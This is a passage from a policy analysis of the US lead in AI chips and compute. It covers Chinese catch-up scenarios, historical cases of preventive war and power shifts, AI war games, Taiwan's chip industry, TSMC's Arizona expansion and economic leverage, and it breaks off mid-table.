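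AnJie Broad reads the rule as covering only data centres outside the United States. If so, Chinese companies could still try to rent chips in the United States, where the authorities could more easily see what they were doing.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Two leading Chinese AI companies have already run into difficulties or expect to. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Business Times. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

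Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Both accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's is a worst-case forecast. The new rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published these accounts, so it can't be why Z.AI missed its November date.

The two American measures affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, which refines a model's skills and produces updates between major releases. Losing overseas compute has more effect on pre-training, the long computation that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. In November Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, an improved version of a model about a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

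Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term. The effect will vary by company, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than some competitors do, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant Lin also interviewed. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. If that works, it will be better evidence of Chinese independence than Huawei's production figures, because DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Huawei chips failed.

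### How long catching up would take

How soon China could match American compute depends on the size of the lead and on how fast each country's compute grows. Suppose the United States has five times as much as China, American compute grows 2.5 times a year and Chinese compute grows 3.5 times. Each year China then gains on the United States by a factor of 3.5/2.5, or 1.4. It catches up after t years, when 1.4 multiplied by itself t times equals 5:

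t = ln 5 / ln 1.4 ≈ 4.8 years.

If American and Chinese compute both grow 2.5-fold each year, the United States keeps its fivefold lead and the absolute gap widens. If the United States starts with 50 units and China with 10, the gap is 40. Two years later they have about 313 and 63, a gap of 250.

| China's yearly growth | American lead after three years | Years until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
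| 2 times | 9.8 times | Never |
| 2.5 times | 5 times | Never |
| 3 times | 2.9 times | 8.8 |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 times | 4.8 |

The American growth rate in this example is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Most of those chips go to the United States. China's rate of 3.5 times a year is much harder to justify. Sustaining it for 4.8 years would mean increasing China's compute about 400-fold. Its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have far less money to spend on chips. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's compute will reach only about 15 percent by 2031.

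China would take longer still to catch up if it had to rely on its own chips. Nvidia makes about 25 times as much compute a year as Huawei. At the same growth rates, with Nvidia's output multiplying by 2.5 each year and Huawei's by 3.5, Huawei would need about 9.6 years to match Nvidia's yearly output. China would still have fewer chips in total at that point, because the United States would have added more every year until then.

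American policy could change these dates faster than Chinese factories could. In the fivefold example, China would catch up about ten months later if the November rule reduced its compute by a quarter, and about two years sooner if the United States instead sold it enough chips to double its compute.

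## What past power shifts, arms races and war games show

No state has ever lost a lead in AI hardware, so the evidence on what might follow is indirect. It includes statistics on past wars, cases in which a government watched a rival catch up in other kinds of power, and exercises in which people act out a crisis over AI. The statistics rest on few wars. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts an average of one great-power war per decade over the past five centuries, or about 50 in all, and they have become less frequent. Nearly all of them came before nuclear weapons.

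### Equal and unequal rivals

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) compared every pair of states from 1816 to 1965 to find the conditions under which wars began. Pairs in which neither side was overwhelmingly stronger were more likely to fight, which supports Organski's view that preponderance keeps the peace. But when Bremer considered the conditions together, the absence of preponderance ranked only fifth of the six that mattered. Being neighbours ranked first, followed by having no alliance, lacking advanced economies and lacking democratic governments, while the involvement of a major power ranked last.

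Bremer called a lead overwhelming only if one state had more than ten times the other's capabilities. The US economy is only about one and a half times the size of China's, so the United States falls far short of that lead in overall power. The two countries are therefore already in the more dangerous group, where neither state has an overwhelming lead, and changes in their shares of chips won't alter that.

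Organski thought parity was dangerous mainly when the challenger was dissatisfied. Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner tested this in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996), using the major powers and several groups of South American states. They counted two states as at parity when the challenger had at least 80 percent of the leading state's power, and took an unusually fast military build-up as a sign of dissatisfaction. War was most likely when a challenger had reached parity and was arming quickly. However, a state may arm quickly because it already expects a war, so the build-up may not measure dissatisfaction.

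Large states also fight more than small ones, because they have more means and more reasons to. Håvard Hegre argues in *Gravitating toward War* (2008) that most studies don't properly account for size. In his results, unequal pairs of states still look less prone to conflict than equal ones. But a state that grows stronger to widen its lead also becomes a larger power, which raises the risk. The United States might therefore gain less safety from extending its lead than a simple comparison of equal and unequal pairs suggests.

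### Power shifts that states see coming

The commitment problem concerns future changes in power, but researchers can't look up what past leaders expected. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) instead used forecasts from a statistical model of future power. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it. This directly supports the preventive-war argument, though a leader who misread the trend would have acted on beliefs quite different from the model's forecasts.

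Laboratory experiments let researchers control what people expect. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had players bargain in two stages. In each, the rising power made an offer, and the declining power accepted it or fought. The rising power's chance of winning a fight went up between the stages. Players fought less often when this increase was smaller, as Fearon's theory predicts. They had nothing at stake comparable to the destruction of a city, so the experiment is better evidence for the theory's logic than for what governments would do.

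### Arms races and rivalry

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a count of disputes between great powers since the early nineteenth century. He found that disputes that followed an arms race nearly always led to war, while other disputes hardly ever did. Paul Diehl repeated the count in 1983 and found a much weaker link between arms races and war.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
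|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Much of the difference comes from the two world wars. Wallace counted each pair of opponents separately, so one large war could supply many of his cases. Diehl combined these pairs and also measured arms races differently. He still found that disputes after an arms race were almost twice as likely to lead to war as other disputes, but that figure is based on three wars.

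In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement. She found that before the Second World War, disputes between states that were both building up their forces tended to escalate, either at once or within about five years. The pattern largely disappeared after 1945, and she gave nuclear weapons as one of the reasons.

All three studies began with disputes, so they would miss any arms race that prevented one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by looking for arms races among long-standing rivals from 1816 to 2000, whether or not a dispute followed. They counted a race when both rivals increased military spending or personnel by at least 8 percent a year for three years. Rivals in arms races had more disputes and wars than other rivals.

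Rivalry itself could still explain much of the connection between arms races and war. Two hostile governments buy weapons because they expect to fight, and they may fight over the quarrel that made them hostile. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rival states and 900 other pairs. Half of the rival pairs race, and 20 percent of each half go to war. Only 5 percent of the other pairs race, and 2 percent go to war whether they race or not. Racing causes no wars in this example, but 11 percent of all the pairs that race go to war, compared with 3 percent of those that don't.

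Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl examined this possibility in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011). They found that arms races are much more common between rivals, and are linked to war mainly in the later stages of a rivalry. They found little connection between arms races and war outside rivalries. An arms race may therefore worsen an old quarrel but be unable to start a war between states with little to fight about.

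The United States and China already have such a quarrel over Taiwan. If it drives both the chip competition and the risk of war, an agreement to slow the competition would reduce the risk only a little. These studies also measure soldiers and military budgets. Compute grows far faster than 8 percent a year in both countries, but companies buy most of it for commercial reasons, so its growth is not an arms race as these studies define one.

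### Allison's sixteen cases

In *Destined for War* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, which is the best-known figure about rising powers. Allison calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

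Allison chose which rivalries to include, so his 16 cases are not a random sample. Even if they were, they would be consistent with a true rate of war anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. Critics such as Steve Chan, in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), object to how he chose and classified the cases. He includes Japan's challenge to the United States before 1941, when the Japanese economy was about a fifth the size of the American one. He lists the First World War as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany, though German leaders in 1914 were at least as worried about the growth of Russia. One of his four peaceful cases is the rise of Germany within Europe since the 1990s, when nobody expected it to fight its allies Britain and France.

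The list also needs a comparison with rivals whose relative power was not changing. Many of the cases last for decades, long enough for a war to start for some other reason. Two states with a constant 2 percent chance of going to war each year would have a 64 percent chance of at least one war in 50 years, even if their relative power never changed.

Only two of the 16 cases began after the invention of nuclear weapons, and neither led to war. Two cases are too few to show that nuclear weapons prevent such wars, but the other 14 are a poor guide to what two nuclear powers would do.

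### The end of the American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to use force before the monopoly ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that such ideas were common in the Air Force and lasted well after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned his speech, and soon afterwards suspended the head of the Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

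American leaders had practical reasons for restraint. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves defeat the Soviet Union or stop its army from overrunning western Europe. The government also thought it had more time, since the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected preventive war because it would probably not be decisive and because most Americans would find it repugnant. Truman chose to build the hydrogen bomb and, after the Korean War began, to rearm on a large scale.

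There was also some interest in giving up the atomic monopoly. According to research that Hatz reviews, the shock of the bomb made people more open between 1944 and 1951 to proposals, such as the Baruch Plan, that would normally have seemed naive. The Cold War, excessive secrecy and domestic politics eroded support for them.

The end of the US nuclear monopoly may have encouraged the Korean War. Stalin approved North Korea's plan to invade the South within months of the first Soviet nuclear test. Historians disagree about how much the bomb influenced him, because the communist victory in China and signs that the United States would not defend South Korea also made an invasion look safer.

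The American lead in compute resembles its former nuclear monopoly in some ways. Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up, as smuggling and distillation help China, and the United States could again badly misjudge its rival's progress. But a bomb test is a single event that aircraft can detect from radioactive dust, whereas China's compute grows gradually and a secretly trained model leaves no such trace. The United States would also be losing only part of a lead, in a technology with many civilian uses, to a country that already has nuclear weapons. It therefore has less reason to attack than it had in 1949, and more to fear from retaliation.

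### American plans against China's bomb

President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb more seriously than most of his advisers did. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options including a blockade, sabotage, an invasion by Taiwanese troops and air strikes. That July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. Officials also discussed commando raids with Taiwan.

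Robert Johnson of the State Department argued against an attack. He thought a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the military balance in Asia, because China would not dare use them against a far stronger opponent. He also argued that an unprovoked strike would do serious political damage and might only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

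Intelligence on China's nuclear program was poor even though American satellites and spy planes had photographed its sites. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium from a plant whose progress they had underestimated. An attack on the sites they considered most important might therefore have missed the plant that supplied the first bomb.

This case resembles a shift in compute more closely than the Soviet one does, because a much stronger country decided to tolerate a rival's progress. That decision depended on a judgement that the bomb would make little difference. An American government that expected Chinese AI to bring decisive military superiority would not have that reason to hold back. Finding the right targets would also be harder, since China could spread its chips among many data centres or rent them abroad. Chip factories would be easier to find than a trained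 model, but attacking them would mean attacking a nuclear power, which China was not until October 1964.

### Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor

In June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq that France had sold to the country and that was not yet operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make nuclear weapons that could destroy Israel. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services opposed the attack, partly because they thought the danger was still years away.

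Conditions were unusually good for Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor. Much of Iraq's project depended on one building above ground, which a few aircraft could destroy with ordinary bombs. Iraq was fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons, so it could do little in return. Israel also had a reason to hurry, because bombing the reactor after it held fuel could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, but Israel suffered no military retaliation.

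The bombing destroyed the reactor but probably increased Saddam's determination to get a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to show that the earlier programme had been poorly organised and that the reactor was ill suited to making weapons material. After the attack, Iraq began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which was well advanced when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991.

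Like Osirak, a data centre is large, conspicuous and hard to protect. But destroying one would remove only a small part of either country's compute, and the victim could replace the chips if it still had a supplier. A strike might also push the victim to hide its most important work. The comparison fits better if one site held most of the chips for a project that seemed close to superintelligence, particularly in a country without nuclear weapons. An attacker might then feel it had to strike before a deadline, as Begin did, because it would expect the project to be harder to stop once it succeeded.

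Of the variables that Burdette and Demelash use, the chance that an attack would work and the likely retaliation explain the difference between these cases better than the size of the expected shift does. American leaders expected a large shift from the Soviet bomb and still did not attack. The first two variables favoured an Israeli attack in 1981, but they would count heavily against an American or Chinese attack on the other's data centres today.

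Three cases can't support a general rule. They also leave out states that went to war over other losses, such as Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after an oil embargo.

### War games about AI

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in RAND's Day After AGI series of exercises. Participants in the series play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security, according to a RAND report on another exercise.

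In the first turn, the players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They discussed what this meant, reviewed options from their staffs and recommended a course of action to the president. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

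Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and considered giving the companies access to sensitive or classified data. They struggled to judge whether China's timetable and the American company's claim were credible, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself.

Players' beliefs about AGI influenced what they were prepared to risk. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Whether players held this belief also affected how seriously they took options that could make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried most about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. All the players had read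 the same scenario, so their disagreement came from views they already held.

This fits the theory that expectations about AI could matter more than the number of chips. But the players acted only for the United States, and the designers wrote China's part in advance, so the exercise can't show how China would respond to an American crash programme, or whether two frightened governments would provoke each other. Designers can explore those questions with games that have a team on each side, such as those Abecassis has seen.

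Language models can also play the leaders in war games. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes simulated crises between two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The first round ended without war, although earlier work by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues and by Kenneth Payne had led the designers to expect escalation. The designers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the second round also ended without war. The players set their own aims in both rounds, so the result may depend more on those aims than on the balance of weapons.

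Running such games more times would not make them a forecast, because the designers choose the crisis, the information and the available options, and players know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Even if six runs were a random sample of real crises and all ended peacefully, the true chance of war could still be as high as 39 percent. Rich Girven of RAND says the exercises aim for preparedness rather than prediction.

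Role-play can reveal problems that planners have overlooked. In September 1964, senior American officials and officers played a game called Sigma II about the growing conflict in Vietnam. In the game, bombing the North failed to break its resistance. This result did not change American policy. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign six months later, and it failed in much the same way.

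### Compute as one part of national power

Most statistical studies of power and war use an index that averages six things: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. By this index China overtook the United States in the 1990s, and no war followed. Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such measures exaggerate the strength of large, poor countries, which must spend much of their output on feeding and policing their own people. Because the index also leaves out computing, findings about parity on it may not apply to parity in chips.

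Suppose compute were added to the index as a seventh component, with the same weight as the others, and the United States and China were equal in everything else. A sevenfold lead in compute would make the United States about 24 percent stronger overall, and losing the whole lead would make the two countries equal. If compute counted for half of the index, the same lead would make the United States 2.2 times as strong as China.

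The earlier example of preventive war, with 10 in dispute and a loss of 1 to each side from fighting, can be used to estimate roughly when losing a lead in compute would give a country reason to attack. Suppose a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined power, and the United States expects to lose its entire sevenfold lead within a year. It would gain by attacking only if compute made up more than two-thirds of national power. If each side would lose more than about 1.6 by fighting, the United States would not gain even if national power depended entirely on compute. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than 1.6.

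The forecasts for Chinese chip production make such a fast loss very unlikely. The result also assumes that leaders know how much compute is worth, but the players in Two Moonshots could not agree on its value. A leader who thought compute made up nearly all of national power, and who expected AI to prevent retaliation, would see more danger in falling behind than this calculation shows.

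## Whether Taiwan's chip industry prevents or invites attack

Most of the chips behind the American lead come from factories in Taiwan, an island that China claims and has never ruled out taking by force. Taiwan's leaders sometimes call those factories a "silicon shield". China and the United States both need the chips, so neither should want a war that would stop production, and the United States has a reason to defend the island. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, appealed to this interest in November 2026 by calling Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in the AI contest with China, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

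The same factories could attract an attack. If American AI began to look decisive, China could slow it by stopping the factories that supply its chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think export controls have made this more tempting, because China has less to lose now that it can't buy most of the best chips. In their view, the danger depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Xi Jinping may not expect artificial general intelligence soon, but rapid progress at American companies and alarming speeches in Washington could change his mind.

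### Who needs the factories

The shield works as described only if both powers depend on Taiwan. The table compares this case with the others, assuming an attack that stops production.

| Who depends on Taiwan's chips | What China would gain or lose | What the United States would lose by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Slows American AI, but loses its own supply | Its main supply of AI chips |
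| Only the United States | Slows American AI and loses few chips | Its main supply of AI chips |
| Only China | Loses its own supply and barely slows American AI | Few chips |
| Neither | Gains and loses little | Few chips |

China has the most reason to attack Taiwan over chips when only the United States depends on them, and the most reason to hold back when only China does. When both countries depend on them, the effect is less certain than supporters of the "silicon shield" argument suggest. A Chinese government that cared mainly about its position relative to the United States might accept losing its own supply, because American companies buy far more of the AI chips and the United States would therefore lose more.

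American dependence is also a weaker reason to fight than it seems. The United States would lose the chips as soon as production stopped, and joining the war would not repair a bombed factory. It has more reason to threaten intervention beforehand, or to break a blockade while the factories still stand. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, argues that even this would be a mistake, because a war with China would do far more harm than a chip shortage. He wrote the paper for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. His advice is sensible if only chips are at stake, but a Chinese planner couldn't be sure that an American president would follow it.

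At the end of 2026, the world is closest to the case in which only the United States depends on Taiwan. China still partly depends on Taiwan, because Taiwanese factories also make many of the older kinds of chips used in cars and appliances.

### Two ways to lose the same lead

Export controls on finished chips reduce China's dependence on Taiwan but not that of the United States. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes two ways this happens. Chinese companies that can't buy TSMC's chips would lose nothing if TSMC stopped making them. The controls also encourage China to build its own factories, and once those work, lifting the controls may not make China dependent again.

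The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres probably has the same effect. Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore needed TSMC to keep producing them. Without that access, they would have one less reason to want peace in Taiwan.

If American factories could replace Taiwan's, the United States would no longer depend on the island for chips. China would then be the only dependent power, unless it had already become self-sufficient, in which case neither power would need Taiwan's chips.

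The same loss of US lead could therefore make Taiwan safer or less safe, depending on how China gets its chips. If China doubled its compute by buying Nvidia chips, a war over Taiwan would cut off its supply of new ones, but a war would hardly affect that supply if the chips came from China's own factories. A smaller US lead might make China less afraid in both cases, but only buying chips would also give it a supply to protect.

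An attack that stopped Taiwan's chip production would keep the American lead in computing power from growing but would not remove it. At the end of 2025 the United States had computing power equal to roughly 12 million H100s, about 10 million more than China. Huawei will probably add the equivalent of less than 1 million in 2026. At that rate China would need more than ten years to catch up, even if the United States never added another chip. But if American computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in the next year, the attack would deny the United States the equivalent of about 18 million H100s. It would therefore appeal mainly to a government that feared what the next few years of chips would make possible.

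### Thompson's case for keeping China dependent

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, wants the United States to restore China's dependence on Taiwan. In 2020, when the Trump administration barred Huawei from using TSMC, he warned that cutting China off would weaken TSMC's value as a deterrent. *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in Stratechery in February 2025, sets out his full plan.

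He argues that Beijing has had good reason to wait because China's military and industrial advantages near Taiwan have been growing. Waiting would become dangerous if the United States seemed about to develop decisive military AI while China was cut off from the necessary chips. China would then do better to move early, especially while American AI still relied on factories China could reach.

Thompson would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let TSMC make Huawei's designs. He would also close loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools, so that Chinese factories could not replace TSMC. While this kept China dependent, the United States would subsidise factories at home, including ones for older kinds of chips. He admits that the plan would free China to advance in AI and might push it to develop its own tools. He calls some of his proposals distasteful and even dangerous.

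In January 2026 Amodei compared selling H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replied in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. He argued that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to eliminate TSMC.

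The plan works only if Beijing expects to keep receiving the chips. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade discourages war when leaders expect it to continue, but can encourage war when they fear losing it. The United States has changed its policy on chip sales several times since 2022. A cautious Chinese government would probably buy whatever chips it could and keep building its own factories, so its dependence might last only as long as the ban on chipmaking tools.

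ICLE explains that supporters of chip controls tend to expect transformative AI within two or three years, while sceptics think it may take ten or more, by which time China could have its own advanced chip industry. If AI advances quickly, controls do the most to preserve the American lead, but China would also gain the most by stopping production in Taiwan. Someone who shares Amodei's forecast still has to decide whether China would be more dangerous with comparable AI or with a reason to strike the factories.

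### Capturing a working factory

Some American officials have worried that China would seize TSMC and use it. In 2022, a Chinese economist called for China to do this if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. McCallion considers seizing and using TSMC close to impossible. A sudden shutdown would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace, and many of the engineers might leave or refuse to work. The factories would also run short of supplies. One industry study found at least 50 bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, most in the United States or allied countries.

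Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, conclude that the whole supply network protects Taiwan, rather than TSMC alone. They call it a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. TSMC needs Dutch lithography machines, which need German optics and light sources. It also uses Japanese chemicals and mostly American design software. If TSMC could make advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a strong reason to capture it. They add that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, can reportedly disable the lithography machines remotely.

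A remote off switch is a good argument against invading Taiwan to get its chip factories, but a much weaker one against attacking to stop their production. If China wanted to deny chips to the United States, the switch would help it do so.

Pham and Scholten acknowledge that China has less to lose once it is forced to replace foreign suppliers. They want narrower export controls with clear conditions for lifting them. They support TSMC's factories in Arizona, which give the United States some insurance, but oppose copying the entire supply chain at home. They concede that this advice assumes a risk of war spread over many years. Someone who expected the danger mostly in the next few years might reasonably prefer to keep the largest possible lead now.

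China might also gain control of TSMC without an invasion. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, imagine the Chinese military holding live-fire exercises around Taiwan and making ships and aircraft stop in China for inspection. Insurers would warn shippers away, and the island would run short of food and fuel. Chinese investors would then offer to buy 51 percent of TSMC, and Beijing would promise to protect Taiwan's trade if the company and Taiwan's government accepted.

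The factories would keep running throughout. The United States would have to decide whether to fire first on ships enforcing inspections, and later whether to cut off supplies to a company that American industry needed. American dependence would then make Washington more hesitant, the opposite of the silicon shield's intended effect. Collins and Erickson consider the scenario unlikely. Staff could quietly sabotage production, and Taiwan could make a takeover harder by giving its government a "golden share" with a veto over any sale of control.

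### Beijing's older reasons

China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, and a 2005 law commits China to using force if Taiwan pursues independence or peaceful unification becomes impossible. Xi has told the armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027. A party congress that may be his last as leader is due late that year, and Taiwan and the United States hold elections in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see these dates as risky because some AI companies expect dramatic progress in the same period. They also list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and corruption in the armed forces.

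McCallion argues that chips can do little to restrain a government with such motives. Fear of losing chips might hold China back, but only until it can make its own. If China would accept war with the United States to get Taiwan, losing some chips won't stop it.

Chips can change China's decision only when its other reasons for and against war nearly balance. Suppose China values control of Taiwan at 100, expects to win a war 60 percent of the time, and would lose 70 by fighting. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 70 = −10, so China does not attack. If China would also lose chips worth 15 because the factories stopped, war is worth −25. But if China no longer needs those chips, and values the resulting slowdown in American AI at 15, war is worth 5 and China attacks. If China would instead lose 120 by fighting, it would not attack in any of these cases.

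McCallion published his paper in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and treated a chip shortage as a side effect of war rather than a possible aim. The missile strike Thompson describes is the clearest example of an attack with that aim. But a strike would expose China to sanctions and war with the United States without gaining it the island, and would turn more Taiwanese against unification. It would make sense only if Chinese leaders feared American AI more than they wanted Taiwan. A blockade seems more likely, since it could both cut off chips and press Taiwan to unify, and Beijing could lift it as part of a deal.

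### What has moved to Arizona

TSMC had one Arizona factory in volume production by December 2026. The factory has used a 4-nanometre process since late 2024, and Apple expects Arizona to supply more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. TSMC is installing equipment in a second factory, which should begin making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. The company aims to have a third making 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade.

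On 4 December Trump attended a groundbreaking ceremony for the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona site. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion there on ten factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, as International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* reports. Most of this is years away. Preparatory work was still under way on the first packaging plant, according to TrendForce, and until it opens, the AI chips made in Arizona have to be finished in Taiwan.

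Taiwan still has more than 90 percent of TSMC's capacity and 87 percent of its staff, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*. It also makes nearly all of the company's 2-nanometre chips, according to a CNBC report cited in UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*.

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said that Arizona will eventually have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*). AI used only a small share of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so in an emergency Arizona's capacity could be enough for AI if phone makers gave up their share and AI's needs did not grow too much. AI chips would still need packaging and memory, and a war over Taiwan could disrupt memory shipments from South Korea.

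The Trump administration is using tariffs to speed up the move of chipmaking to the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September 2026 that companies that do not make chips there would have to pay the tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). But a Taiwanese official quoted in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) said that Arizona is short of water and workers, and that TSMC has trouble getting visas for foreign staff. Taiwan's government also has reason to keep the newest chipmaking processes at home, since they help it win American support.

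Moving chip production to the United States could lead Beijing to attack sooner or to wait. Beijing would attack before Arizona's plants could operate without Taiwan if it mainly wanted to slow American AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not expect the plants to reach that point before 2030. If Beijing mainly wanted the island, it might wait until the United States had less reason to defend it, and Pham and Scholten also fear that American interest would fade. Beijing has long put politics first, which makes waiting more likely. Waiting would lower the risk of war in the next few years but could leave Taiwan with less American protection afterwards.

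## Economic harm, coercion and whether trade restrictions lead to conflict

Losing the lead in AI hardware could make the United States poorer even without a war, because American firms could lose income and investment to foreign competitors. The country could also become more vulnerable to being cut off by suppliers, or lose its own power to cut off others. Either change could also affect the risk of war, because a government that expects to lose supplies it needs may decide to fight for them.

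### Income, exposure and leverage

American chip firms have lost most of the Chinese market for AI chips but are still growing quickly. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. It expects $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing sales in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Because memory is scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China probably goes to another buyer. The lost market would matter more if demand fell elsewhere or if Huawei won customers in other countries. If competitors took 25% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, the company would lose about $108 billion in revenue a year at the current rate.

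Investors could lose much more, because the largest American technology companies make up over 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500, a leading index of American shares, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). If investors stopped expecting those companies to lead in AI, they might stop paying for the data centres that maintain the lead.

The United States already depends on foreign supplies that could be cut off. Most of its AI chips come from Taiwan. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and has 32 percent of the capacity for making older chips. If China also made the best AI chips, it could threaten to withhold those too. Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, so that danger is distant for now.

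A country could lose the power to cut others off from AI chips while it still earns most of the income from selling them. Edward Fishman, a former State Department official writing in Foreign Affairs, argues that this power requires a near monopoly. Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips. Suppose a target needs 20 of every 100 chips the world makes. If firms outside the leader's control make 15, the target can't get all the chips it needs, even by outbidding all their other customers. If they make 30, the target can buy all 20 from them, though at a higher price. The leader could therefore lose its leverage while still making 70 percent of the world's chips.

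### The cost of losing Taiwan's chips

Treasury Secretary Bessent has said a blockade of Taiwan that destroyed its chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse", according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. Economists have tried to estimate the economic damage.

Bloomberg Economics bases its estimate on a blockade that would cut off 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. It assumes factories that use chips would cut production by about the same proportions, because a carmaker can't finish a car that lacks one essential chip. It then adds the effects on other industries, trade and financial markets. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics & Peace, gives a lower estimate for a blockade. A confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, described by Taiwan News, gives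 the highest American figure.

| Estimate | World output | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of Humanity, blockade | −2.8% | −7% | Not given |
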